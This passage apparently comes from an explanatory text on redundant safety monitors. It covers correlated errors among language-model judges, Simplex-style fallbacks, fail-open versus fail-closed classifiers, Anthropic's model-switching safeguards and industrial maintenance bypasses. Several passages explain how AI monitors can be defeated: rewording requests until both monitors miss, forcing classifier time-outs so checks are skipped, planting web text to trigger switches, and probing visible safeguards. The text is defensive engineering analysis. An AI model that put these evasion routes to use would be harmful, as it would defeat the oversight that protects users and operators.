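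Suppose 1,000 dangerous requests arrive, of which 900 are easy (θ = 5 per cent) and 100 are hard (θ = 55 per cent). Each monitor misses 10 per cent overall, as in the earlier voting example.

| | One monitor misses | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy requests | 45 | 2.25 | 0.1 |
| 100 hard requests | 55 | 30.25 | 16.6 |
| Total | 100 | 32.5 | 16.7 |
| Total if errors were independent | 100 | 10 | 1 |

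The second monitor stops two-thirds of what the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths, and the third stops only about half of the rest. Nearly all the requests that get through are hard ones.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty for each request. Covariance then replaces variance in the model, and it measures whether requests that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. If the two methods share only half of their hard requests, both monitors miss the same 20 of the 1,000. If they share none, both miss the same 7.5, which is fewer than if their failures were independent. The methods therefore need to differ in which requests are hard for them. Changing the people is not enough to ensure this, and Ron and colleagues' evidence suggests that changing the coding agent or the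 programming language is not enough either.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers have more reason to worry about shared errors among language models than among students, because the models learn from overlapping collections of text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and from 71 models on another set of 14,042. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer an average of 42 per cent of the time in the first set and 60 per cent in the second. Random guessing would have produced agreement 13 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

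Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often than others. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture, which suggests that the problem will grow as models improve. However, a monitor usually has only two verdicts to choose from, so two monitors that are both wrong about a request necessarily agree. This measure leaves out how often both are wrong at once, which is more useful for assessing redundancy.

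Several experiments in 2026 measured shared errors among judges, which are language models that grade the output of others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Even unanimous verdicts were correct only 91 per cent of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because human readers disagreed strongly on a third of the items. More elaborate vote weighting recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors.

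Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Then n judges carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For Kohli's panel, ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges could raise this only to about 1/ρ, or 2.6, a ceiling like the limit from beta for level switches.

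Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges at picking the better of two answers. Errors were more correlated among the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of answers chosen to test safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the three voting together were right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71 per cent.

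Yang's experiment is the closest match to the company with three monitors on its server agent. Yang tested a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a monitor ought to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 per cent of the time, but both missed 5.2 per cent, so when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The patterns missed 13.4 per cent, but only 1.3 per cent got past both the patterns and one of those judges, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

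Yang does not claim to have shown that rules and judges are independent. A statistical test did not establish independence, partly because seven joint misses were too few. The result also depends on what counts as a miss. One judge often asked for human review instead of deciding, and five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether such a request counted as catching the danger.

### What the monitors have in common

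Training data is the hardest shared cause to remove. If no public text describes a new way of causing harm, every model that learned from public text may fail to recognise it. Developers can add a second shared gap when they label examples from the same list of forbidden topics, because no classifier is then trained to detect a danger the list omits. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) names shared evaluation methods as another cause. Two teams with the same test set will fix the same faults and leave the same ones in place.

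Monitors that share a base model are more closely linked, and the operator may not know that they share one. Kim and colleagues found two models, one sold by Google and one by the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. An operator can also lose diversity without changing anything. When Yang requested one version of a judge, the provider supplied a different version for 50 of 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only trace of the change was a field in the response records. If two channels each request a model by a name that the provider can redirect, they could end up running the same model.

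Monitors with different designs can still share an input. All of Yang's monitors read only the text of the proposed action, so they could all miss an action that looks harmless as text but does harm because of the state of the server. In self-driving cars, the shared input may come from inside the network. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, review detectors that warn when a vision model is given inputs it may not handle reliably. Several of these detectors use the model's softmax output, the probabilities calculated from its scores in the last step. Pitale and colleagues do not count them as independent checks, because an overconfident softmax can mislead them all.

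Shared infrastructure includes the server that runs the classifiers, the configuration file that sets their thresholds and the software that does the blocking. A fault in any of these can disable good and bad monitors alike, as in a case described later, where one testing switch turned off both blocking and logging. The beta factor fits this cause best, because such a fault starts at a particular moment and lasts until someone repairs it. This cause is also the simplest to remedy, by hosting the channels separately. Buying the second monitor from another company may separate the hosting but do little about shared training data.

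Estimates differ on how much of the overlap comes from the difficulty of the requests. Kohli attributes only 7 per cent of the panel's lost accuracy to items that people find hard, or 13.5 per cent with a finer division of the items. Yang attributes 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which other monitors define "hard". These results conflict less than they seem to, because Eckhardt and Lee's model counts a request as hard if monitors of that kind tend to miss it, and language models may well share difficulties that people do not have.

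### Making the channels differ

In Yang's tests, adding a different method helped more than adding another judge. Yang took every possible trio of the four judges and added either the remaining judge or the fixed patterns. Across the four trios, the patterns caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, and the extra judge caught 22 (counting a request for human review as a miss). Extending the patterns to cover cloud services cut their own miss rate by a fifth, but the combined systems caught nothing new because the judges already caught almost all of those actions. A developer who improves each monitor separately may therefore spend money on dangers that another monitor already stops.

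However, a monitor that makes different errors from the others is useful only if it is also competent. The patterns missed 53 per cent of a set of actions from areas they did not cover, so adding them would still let through roughly half of what a judge missed. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they mixed strong and weak models. The errors of strong judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, and adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for three strong judges alone.

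Using different inputs can separate channels more thoroughly than using different models. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design for self-driving cars in which a learned system drives and a simple safety layer checks for obstacles with a laser scanner. Geometry guarantees that the scanner's algorithm detects any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the safety layer detects only that something is there, and in the original design its only response is a full stop.

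Safety standards forbid such a layer from using the learned system's output, because errors could then spread from one to the other. Bansal and colleagues relax this rule where they can show that neither the borrowed information nor the supervised obstacle detector depends on the other, as with lane markings in their example. The equivalent check for a reviewing model would be whether the reasoning it reads comes from the agent it judges. In the example company it does, so an agent that misunderstands its task could pass the misunderstanding on to the reviewer.

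### A channel that may be perfect

Another reason aviation engineers pair complex and simple channels is that the complex one can then meet looser development requirements. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard arrangement in which a simple monitor supervises a complex function and can disconnect its output. The monitor has to meet the strictest requirements, which is feasible because it is small enough to verify.

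Littlewood and Rushby showed how to calculate with such a pair. Let p(A) be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand. Let p(B) be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that would make it fail on at least one possible demand. Then:

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p(A) × p(B)

Channel B can fail only if it is imperfect, and at worst an imperfect B fails whenever channel A does. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so hard demands cannot connect it with A's failures. The chance that both fail is therefore at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, even if the two channels do not fail independently. If A misses 10 per cent of dangers and there is a 5 per cent chance that B has a flaw, at most 0.5 per cent of dangers should get past both.

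The 5 per cent is a degree of belief that must be based on proof, review and testing. If both channels were built from the same misread requirement, both numbers will be too low, and multiplying these separate best guesses will understate the risk.

For the server agent, B could be a permission setting that prevents the agent's account from deleting customer data. "This account may not delete from this database" is a complete specification, and an engineer can check the setting against it. The rule checker cannot serve as B, because anyone can name a dangerous command that is missing from its list. Its p(B) is 1, so the guarantee from the formula is no stronger than for A alone. The permission setting covers only deletion and would not stop the agent from sending passwords outside the company. An engineer who widens the agent's permissions for maintenance also raises p(B) to 1 until the permissions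 are restored.

### Does hardware arithmetic apply to AI monitors?

Arguments for layering AI protections often multiply the layers' failure probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the standard version, in which one safety technique fails with probability 0.01 and several independent techniques, five by this arithmetic, all fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The paper then discusses whether AI safety techniques share failure modes. If even one failure in a hundred has a cause that defeats all five techniques, the probability that they all fail is about 10⁻⁴, a million times higher.

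For outages, the hardware formulas apply almost unchanged. A classifier service crashes, loses its connection or stops receiving data at some rate (L), an operator discovers this after some time (T), and some share of the causes (beta) also disables the other monitors. A company can estimate all three from its own incident records. The formulas are also useful for judgement errors if a developer replaces the product of the separate miss rates with the measured rate of joint misses. Yang's comparison of a rule layer with a fourth judge is one such calculation, and it could change a purchasing decision. As the coding agents' votes showed, redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are not independent.

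The first objection to the formulas is that a learned or rule-based monitor has no fixed miss rate to put into them. Yang's rules missed 6 per cent of dangerous actions in two collections and 53 per cent in the third. Fenn and colleagues write that engineers have no broadly accepted method for determining the failure rates of learned components.

Testing also cannot confirm very small probabilities. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two monitors jointly miss fewer than one danger in a million, a developer would need about three million dangerous test cases with no joint miss. In one of Yang's collections, none of 129 actions got past both the rules and a judge, but that result is still compatible with a joint miss rate of 2 per cent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot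 show that separately written programs fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical software needs. They also judged the other arguments for independence too weak for engineers to assume it.

Unlike liquid in a tank, an adversary can search for a monitor's weaknesses. A person who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording a request until something works. In the example of 1,000 requests, 3 per cent of the dangerous ones get past both monitors. Someone who has learned to send only the hard kind gets past both 30 per cent of the time, although neither monitor has changed. Yang's measurements were made without such an attacker, and Yang warns against relying on them where one exists. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, a sufficiently persistent attacker pushes p(A) towards 1, and the only protection left is the chance that B is perfect.

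## How control passes to a backup

Some systems still need to be controlled after a monitor disconnects a faulty controller. A tank is safe once its inlet valve closes, but an aircraft still has to be flown. If a company suspends an AI agent that manages its servers halfway through moving a database, customers' records may end up split between two incomplete copies. When a system needs continued control, the monitor protects it by switching to a fallback, a simpler or more restricted component that takes over. Even a monitor that detects every danger fails if it switches too late or the fallback isn't ready.

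### The Simplex architecture

Many designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems*, trace it to engineers who wanted to try out complex new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has four parts:

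- The primary controller runs the system in normal operation. It performs well, but nobody has verified that it is always safe. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
- The backup controller does something simple, such as braking to a halt. Engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe from any state within a known range.
- The monitor checks whether the system is about to leave that range.
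- The decision module sends either the primary's command or the backup's to the motors and brakes, and determines when the primary gets control back.

Run-time assurance is the general term for checking and correcting a controller while it operates. Its main advantage, according to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), is that the safety guarantee does not depend on how the primary controller works. A developer can therefore retrain a neural network every week without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

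In one variant, even the backup can be an unverified neural network. The backup proposes escape routes, and the monitor checks each one and stores the latest one that passes. If the backup later fails to find a safe route, the system follows the stored one.

### When to switch, and when to switch back

The monitor has to switch to the backup before something goes wrong, while the backup can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

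For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the switching condition is a distance. A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop. It also travels vτ during the delay τ between the moment the monitor should react and the moment the brakes take hold. The monitor therefore has to switch while the gap is still at least

d = vτ + v²/2a

The delay covers the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation, the switch itself and the response of the brakes. With a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distances are:

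| Speed | Braking distance | Gap needed with 0.5 s delay | Gap needed with 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m | 105 m | 120 m |

Suppose a car's monitor switches to the backup when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from an obstacle, but the delay before braking is a full second instead of the planned half-second. The car has 30 metres left when it starts braking, and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the delay is as planned but a wet road halves the deceleration, the car hits at 14 m/s. The calculation should also allow for the worst that the primary controller might do before the backup takes over. If the primary controller accelerates the car at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, the car needs just over 54 metres to stop instead of 50.

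The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. The simplest rule returns control to the primary controller as soon as the gap exceeds d again. Suppose the brakes work better than planned and slow the car at 7 m/s². After a second of braking, the car is down to 13 m/s and the gap is slightly larger than d, so the primary controller regains control. But it still hasn't detected the obstacle, so it accelerates, and the backup has to take over again almost immediately. Engineers call this rapid switching chatter. It wears out brakes and motors and makes the ride unpleasant.

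The usual remedy for chatter is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for passing it to the backup. If returning control requires 20 metres more than d, the car in the example brakes to a halt about 11 metres from the obstacle and the backup keeps control. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as the end of a fixed period or a human decision. Latching prevents chatter, but the car stands still until the obstacle moves or somebody intervenes.

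A car's stopping distance can be calculated with a simple formula, but many systems have no such formula. Engineers can try to work out the safe range in advance, but this becomes intractable for complicated systems and often gives a range much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre several times a second and switch to the backup when the simulated manoeuvre comes too close to danger. This method handles changing surroundings better, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

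### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Since the autumn of 2014, F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to pull up. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

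In Simplex terms, the pilot is the primary controller and the roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre is the backup. Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path meets the terrain plus a buffer, the system starts the manoeuvre, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground. The F-16 version always flies the same manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and which matches pilots' training.

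Pilots disliked early activations, so the engineers needed to know how late the system could acceptably activate. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers measured how much time was left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An activation with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

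Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They say this order was critical in getting the system accepted. The manoeuvre is unavailable during landing and aerial refuelling, which amounts to an operating bypass. Pilots can interrupt it, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

Auto GCAS is also fail-open, meaning it does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This makes sense while the pilot is conscious and flying, but Auto GCAS would not have saved the unconscious student over Arizona if the navigation had failed in the same minute.

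ASTM International, a standards organisation, has since published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standard places most of the verification burden on the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic, which allows the aircraft to use a primary controller that could not be certified by existing methods.

F3269 also covers aircraft with several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. When two dangers coincide, the decision module must choose which backup to use. One experimental design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. The standard's second edition also allows for filters, which change the primary's command only as much as safety requires instead of replacing it. Filters avoid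 chatter but generally need more computing power.

### Experiments with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues built two small systems in which a neural network was the primary controller. They ran the monitor and the backup in a separate virtual machine so that a crash or an intrusion on the neural network's side could not affect the monitor or the backup.

In one system, the network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor used the angles and speeds to compute an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the range from which the backup can reliably recover. It switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and switched back only when the index had fallen to 0.1. It ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the backup took over and brought it close to balance,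 and the monitor then returned control to the network.

The slowest complete cycle took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4. The guarantee also had a gap, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable range before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor should judge the predicted next state instead of the current one, but Nesti and colleagues omitted the prediction because time and computing resources were limited. They relied on their estimate of the range being cautious, and they report that the problem never occurred in extensive tests.

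The other system was a wheeled rover in a corridor, with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The monitor used only a laser scanner, which measured distances every 100 milliseconds. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a human operator acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the box triggered a stop within one scan. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the speed limits took effect in the bends and it finished the course.

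These demonstrations covered only a few runs, so they do not provide a failure rate. The researchers kept the safety distances at the sides small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger distances would have caused many false stops. They justified this by saying that the network never commanded more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit.

Bansal and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a backup that intervenes too readily. They started with the self-driving design described earlier, whose safety layer can only bring the car to a full stop. They compared three systems in a driving simulator: a learned driver alone, the driver with that safety layer, and the driver with an improved layer that also used the learned system's lane markings. The improved layer still braked for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but for one in the next lane it only released the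 accelerator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. Each system drove ten times in each of two situations, for 60 runs in all.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With full-stop safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane-aware safety layer | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

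No system hit the obstacle in the next lane, but nine of the full-stop layer's ten runs ended in an unnecessary halt. The lane-aware layer avoided most of these halts, though its completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer warn the primary controller before replacing it. The layer sends the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new route, then takes over only if that route is also unsafe. In a different simulator, the car reached its destination in 29 of 39 runs with this method. The learned driver in the main experiment could not accept such instructions, so the researchers have not tested both improvements together. Their guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and it does not cover wrong lane markings. If the car misjudges both the lane and the obstacle, the lane-aware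 layer can be less safe than the one it replaces.

### When the switch fails

The calculations so far assume that the switch works. Suppose a system has one running unit and an identical spare that stays off until needed, called a cold standby. Let L now be the rate at which a running unit fails from any cause, and let c be the probability that the switch works. The switch works only if something detects the failure, transfers control and starts the spare.

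The system can survive for t hours in two ways. The first unit may last the whole time, with probability e^(−Lt). Otherwise it fails at some moment s, the switch works, and the spare lasts for the remaining t − s hours. The probability density for a failure at s followed by survival of the spare is Le^(−Ls) × e^(−L(t−s)), which equals Le^(−Lt) whatever the value of s. Adding this up over all moments between 0 and t gives Lte^(−Lt), and multiplying by c allows for the switch. The reliability of the system is therefore

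R = e^(−Lt)(1 + cLt)

In hot standby, the spare runs alongside the first unit and can fail before it is needed. The reliability is e^(−Lt) + c(1 − e^(−Lt))e^(−Lt). The table gives the probability that the system fails when Lt = 0.01, so that a single unit has about a 1 per cent chance of failing.

| Probability that the switch works (c) | Cold standby | Hot standby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
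| 0.99 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.95 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.90 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0 (no usable spare) | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

With a switch that fails one time in 20, the cold-standby system is eleven times as likely to fail as it would be with a perfect switch. Once the switch fails more often than about one time in 200, it causes more system failures than the spare does. Beyond that point, an engineer gains more by improving the switch than by buying a better spare.

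If the switch has any chance of working, cold standby looks slightly better, because the formula assumes that a unit cannot fail while it is off. In practice a stored unit can deteriorate unnoticed, while many faults in a running unit show up as it runs. A cold spare also has to start up, which lowers c. Hot standby with c = 0.99 is more reliable than cold standby with c = 0.95, and it takes over faster. At 20 m/s the car travels 20 metres during each second of delay, so a backup that takes half a minute to start is no use. For a chat service, a hot spare classifier roughly doubles the cost of monitoring, while a cold one may need minutes to load.

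The formula also assumes that the two units fail independently, which identical copies of a program rarely do. The backup in a Simplex design therefore works differently from the primary.

### When a classifier gives no answer

Software that sends a chatbot's replies through a classifier waits a limited time for each score. If no score arrives in time, the software can release the reply unchecked (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed).

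Failing closed and failing open are both tolerable in the earlier example of a chat service with a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, if one check in 1,000 times out at random. If the service fails closed, it blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day, a tenth of what a classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate already blocks. If it fails open, it lets one harmful request through unchecked every ten days, while a classifier with a 10 per cent miss rate lets through ten a day.

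During an hour-long classifier outage, a fail-closed service turns away about 42,000 harmless requests. Users who try again add to the load, which can prolong the outage if overload caused it. A fail-open service keeps running and lets about four harmful requests through unchecked. Its users notice nothing, and the operator might not either unless the software counts missing scores and raises an alarm.

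Failing open is riskier when an attacker can cause the time-out. If very long or oddly formatted texts slow the classifier down, an attacker can send his request in that form and avoid the check every time. The same trick gets his request blocked if the service fails closed, though he could block everyone else's requests too by sending enough such texts. A developer therefore has good reason to fail closed if the main concern is a rare catastrophe, but may prefer to fail open if it is ordinary rudeness.

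There are options between the two. The software could fall back on a small classifier that runs on the same machine as the chatbot, or answer only simple questions until the main classifier returns. For the server agent, the company could again limit the agent to reading files. Each is a small Simplex design in which a missing answer is one of the conditions for switching to the backup.

### Sending flagged requests to another model

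A service can also switch models when the classifier is working and flags a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the company believed could cause serious damage through cyberattacks without safeguards. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice.

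The main advantage of this design is that a user whose harmless question triggers a classifier gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. This allowed Anthropic to set its thresholds cautiously. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, but fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved any switch, according to Anthropic's early data.

The case for Opus 4.8's safety as a backup is that it is less capable, not that it has been verified in the Simplex sense. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, and it has safeguards of its own. By August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic says cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. This argument depends on one model being less capable than the other, so it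 needs checking again whenever Anthropic replaces either of them.

In Anthropic's published cyberattack evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. But Anthropic ran these evaluations in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, so they did not measure how far an attacker would get with the answers from Opus 4.8.

The rules for switching back resemble those in control systems. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the chat stays with the fallback model until the user selects Fable 5 again. The classifiers may then trigger another switch if the flagged text is still in the conversation. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Because the classifiers check web pages and files that the model reads, as well as what the user types, an attacker might be able to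 switch other people's sessions to the weaker model by planting text on a web page.

Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for these developers, describes several ways in which the switch can fail to happen:

- Without a configured fallback, a refusal arrives as a normal, successful response with a special stop reason. A program that looks only for error codes may treat an empty reply as an answer.
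- If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect.
- Only a classifier's decision triggers the switch. If Fable 5 itself is overloaded or breaks down, the developer gets an error, so this fallback does not protect against outages.

In the first two cases the arrangement fails closed. The service also keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation, and sends later requests straight to that model. This latch avoids repeated attempts that would almost certainly end in refusal.

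A switch can also come too late, after the user has received part of the reply. Fable 5 sends its reply piece by piece, and a classifier may stop it partway through. On a streamed reply, the fallback model then continues from there. Anthropic tells developers to discard Fable 5's unfinished text, but a malicious user can keep whatever has already arrived.

### Switching without telling the user

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that it appeared in a 319-page safety document. When users asked for help with some kinds of advanced AI development, the system downgraded the answer without telling them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a less capable model answered, but Tech Jack Solutions, a less authoritative source, describes a weakened response instead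 of a change of model.

Researchers objected within a day. Silicon Canals quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who called the restriction "secret sabotage" and said it supported the suspicion that companies use safety to shut out competitors. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the restriction would widen Anthropic's lead because it did not apply to the company's own staff. He thought the laboratory with the best model should be the one to give up using it for frontier research.

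Anthropic had a technical reason for keeping the safeguards invisible. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the forum user frb reposted the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker can learn from each notice which wording triggered the switch and rephrase until no notice appears. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms.

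Keeping the switch secret may help against attackers, but it also harms honest users. A researcher who compares Fable 5 with other models will publish wrong results if a weaker model wrote some of the answers. A programmer may spend days searching his own work for a fault that the switch caused. For these users, a silent switch is a hidden failure, since the service appears to work normally while delivering less than they asked for. Auto GCAS, by contrast, has to notify the pilot whenever it takes or returns control.

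On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction itself, citing its terms of service and national security.

Visible switching also lets evaluators keep accurate records. According to *Fallbacks*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's testing software now records which model produced each answer. The fallback setting works only through Anthropic's own service. On three other cloud platforms, the software ignores the setting and gives a warning. The same test of Fable 5 could therefore produce answers from an Opus model on one platform and refusals on another.

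## How maintenance bypasses are designed in plants and reactors

In a maintenance bypass, technicians remove protection that may be working well, while the danger it guards against is still present. This differs from a fallback, which takes over because something has gone wrong. Plants allow bypasses because many tests and repairs would otherwise require a shutdown.

If operators had to wait for a planned shutdown before each test, hidden failures would last longer. The NRC's *Issue 120*, a review opened in 1985, concerned older reactors whose operators could test some protection system relays only during outages, typically 18 months apart. The NRC wanted a test every six months. Based on data from one reactor, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, the estimated probability that a relay would fail on demand was 2.2 × 10⁻³ with 18-month testing and 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ with six-month testing. The LT/2 formula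 predicts this threefold difference.

Bypasses also prevent spurious trips. A sensor with a loose connection may send false signals for days until its replacement arrives, and each one could stop the plant. Restarting the plant is hazardous, so a short bypass can be safer.

But the NRC found that testing a running plant could interact subtly with other safety systems, and that more frequent testing leads to more human error and more time with reduced redundancy. The agency closed the review in 1993 without imposing new requirements.

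### From request to removal

Suppose three level sensors protect a petrol tank under two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, and one of them has begun to drift. The maintenance team wants to replace it while the pipeline keeps delivering.

The work starts with a request and a risk assessment. The assessment has to cover what the sensor protects against, how often a demand occurs, what other protection remains and how long the job will take. The demand rate in the design documents may be out of date. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a refinery heater with a low fuel-gas pressure trip that the designers expected to act about once in 30 years. Budget cuts then reduced maintenance of the gas filters from every three months to once a year. The filters clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years, although technicians had tested the safety system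 on schedule and its design had not changed. A bypass assessment based on the design documents would have underestimated the chance of a demand during the work by a factor of about 30.

If the risk is acceptable, a supervisor issues a signed permit that lists the sensor, the reason for the work, the person responsible, the compensating measure and the time the bypass expires. The supervisor should come from operations rather than maintenance, because the operators have to run the tank with less protection.

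A bypass usually requires two actions. The consultancy Kenexis recommends a key switch, labelled "Bypass Enable", with its own wire to the safety controller. The controller ignores every bypass request unless an operator has turned the key to "enable". The operator then uses a screen to select the one sensor that needs work. A mistaken click or a fault in the screen software therefore cannot start a bypass by itself.

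Kenexis normally allows bypasses only on the controller's inputs (the sensor signals), not on its outputs. Bypassing one level sensor removes a single measurement, whereas bypassing the inlet valve would disable every protective function that closes it, including any that respond to fire or a gas leak. This rule is stricter than the practice in the pressure-sensor test described earlier, where the control room inhibited an output.

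Operators' screens usually communicate with the safety controller over a data link, and the key also helps if that link fails while a bypass is active. Kenexis considers several responses to such a failure. The controller could shut the process down, which is safe but rarely acceptable. It could remove all bypasses automatically, but a sensor disassembled for maintenance might then trip the plant. With the key switch, the bypass stays in place, an alarm reports the broken link, and an operator can turn the key back to remove every bypass without using the screens. The sensor stays bypassed until somebody acts, so this arrangement depends on the alarm and on an operator who knows what the key does.

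During maintenance, the control room needs a continuous display of the bypass, because an acknowledged alarm is easy to forget. A written bypass log keeps the next shift aware of the bypass after the people who approved the job go home.

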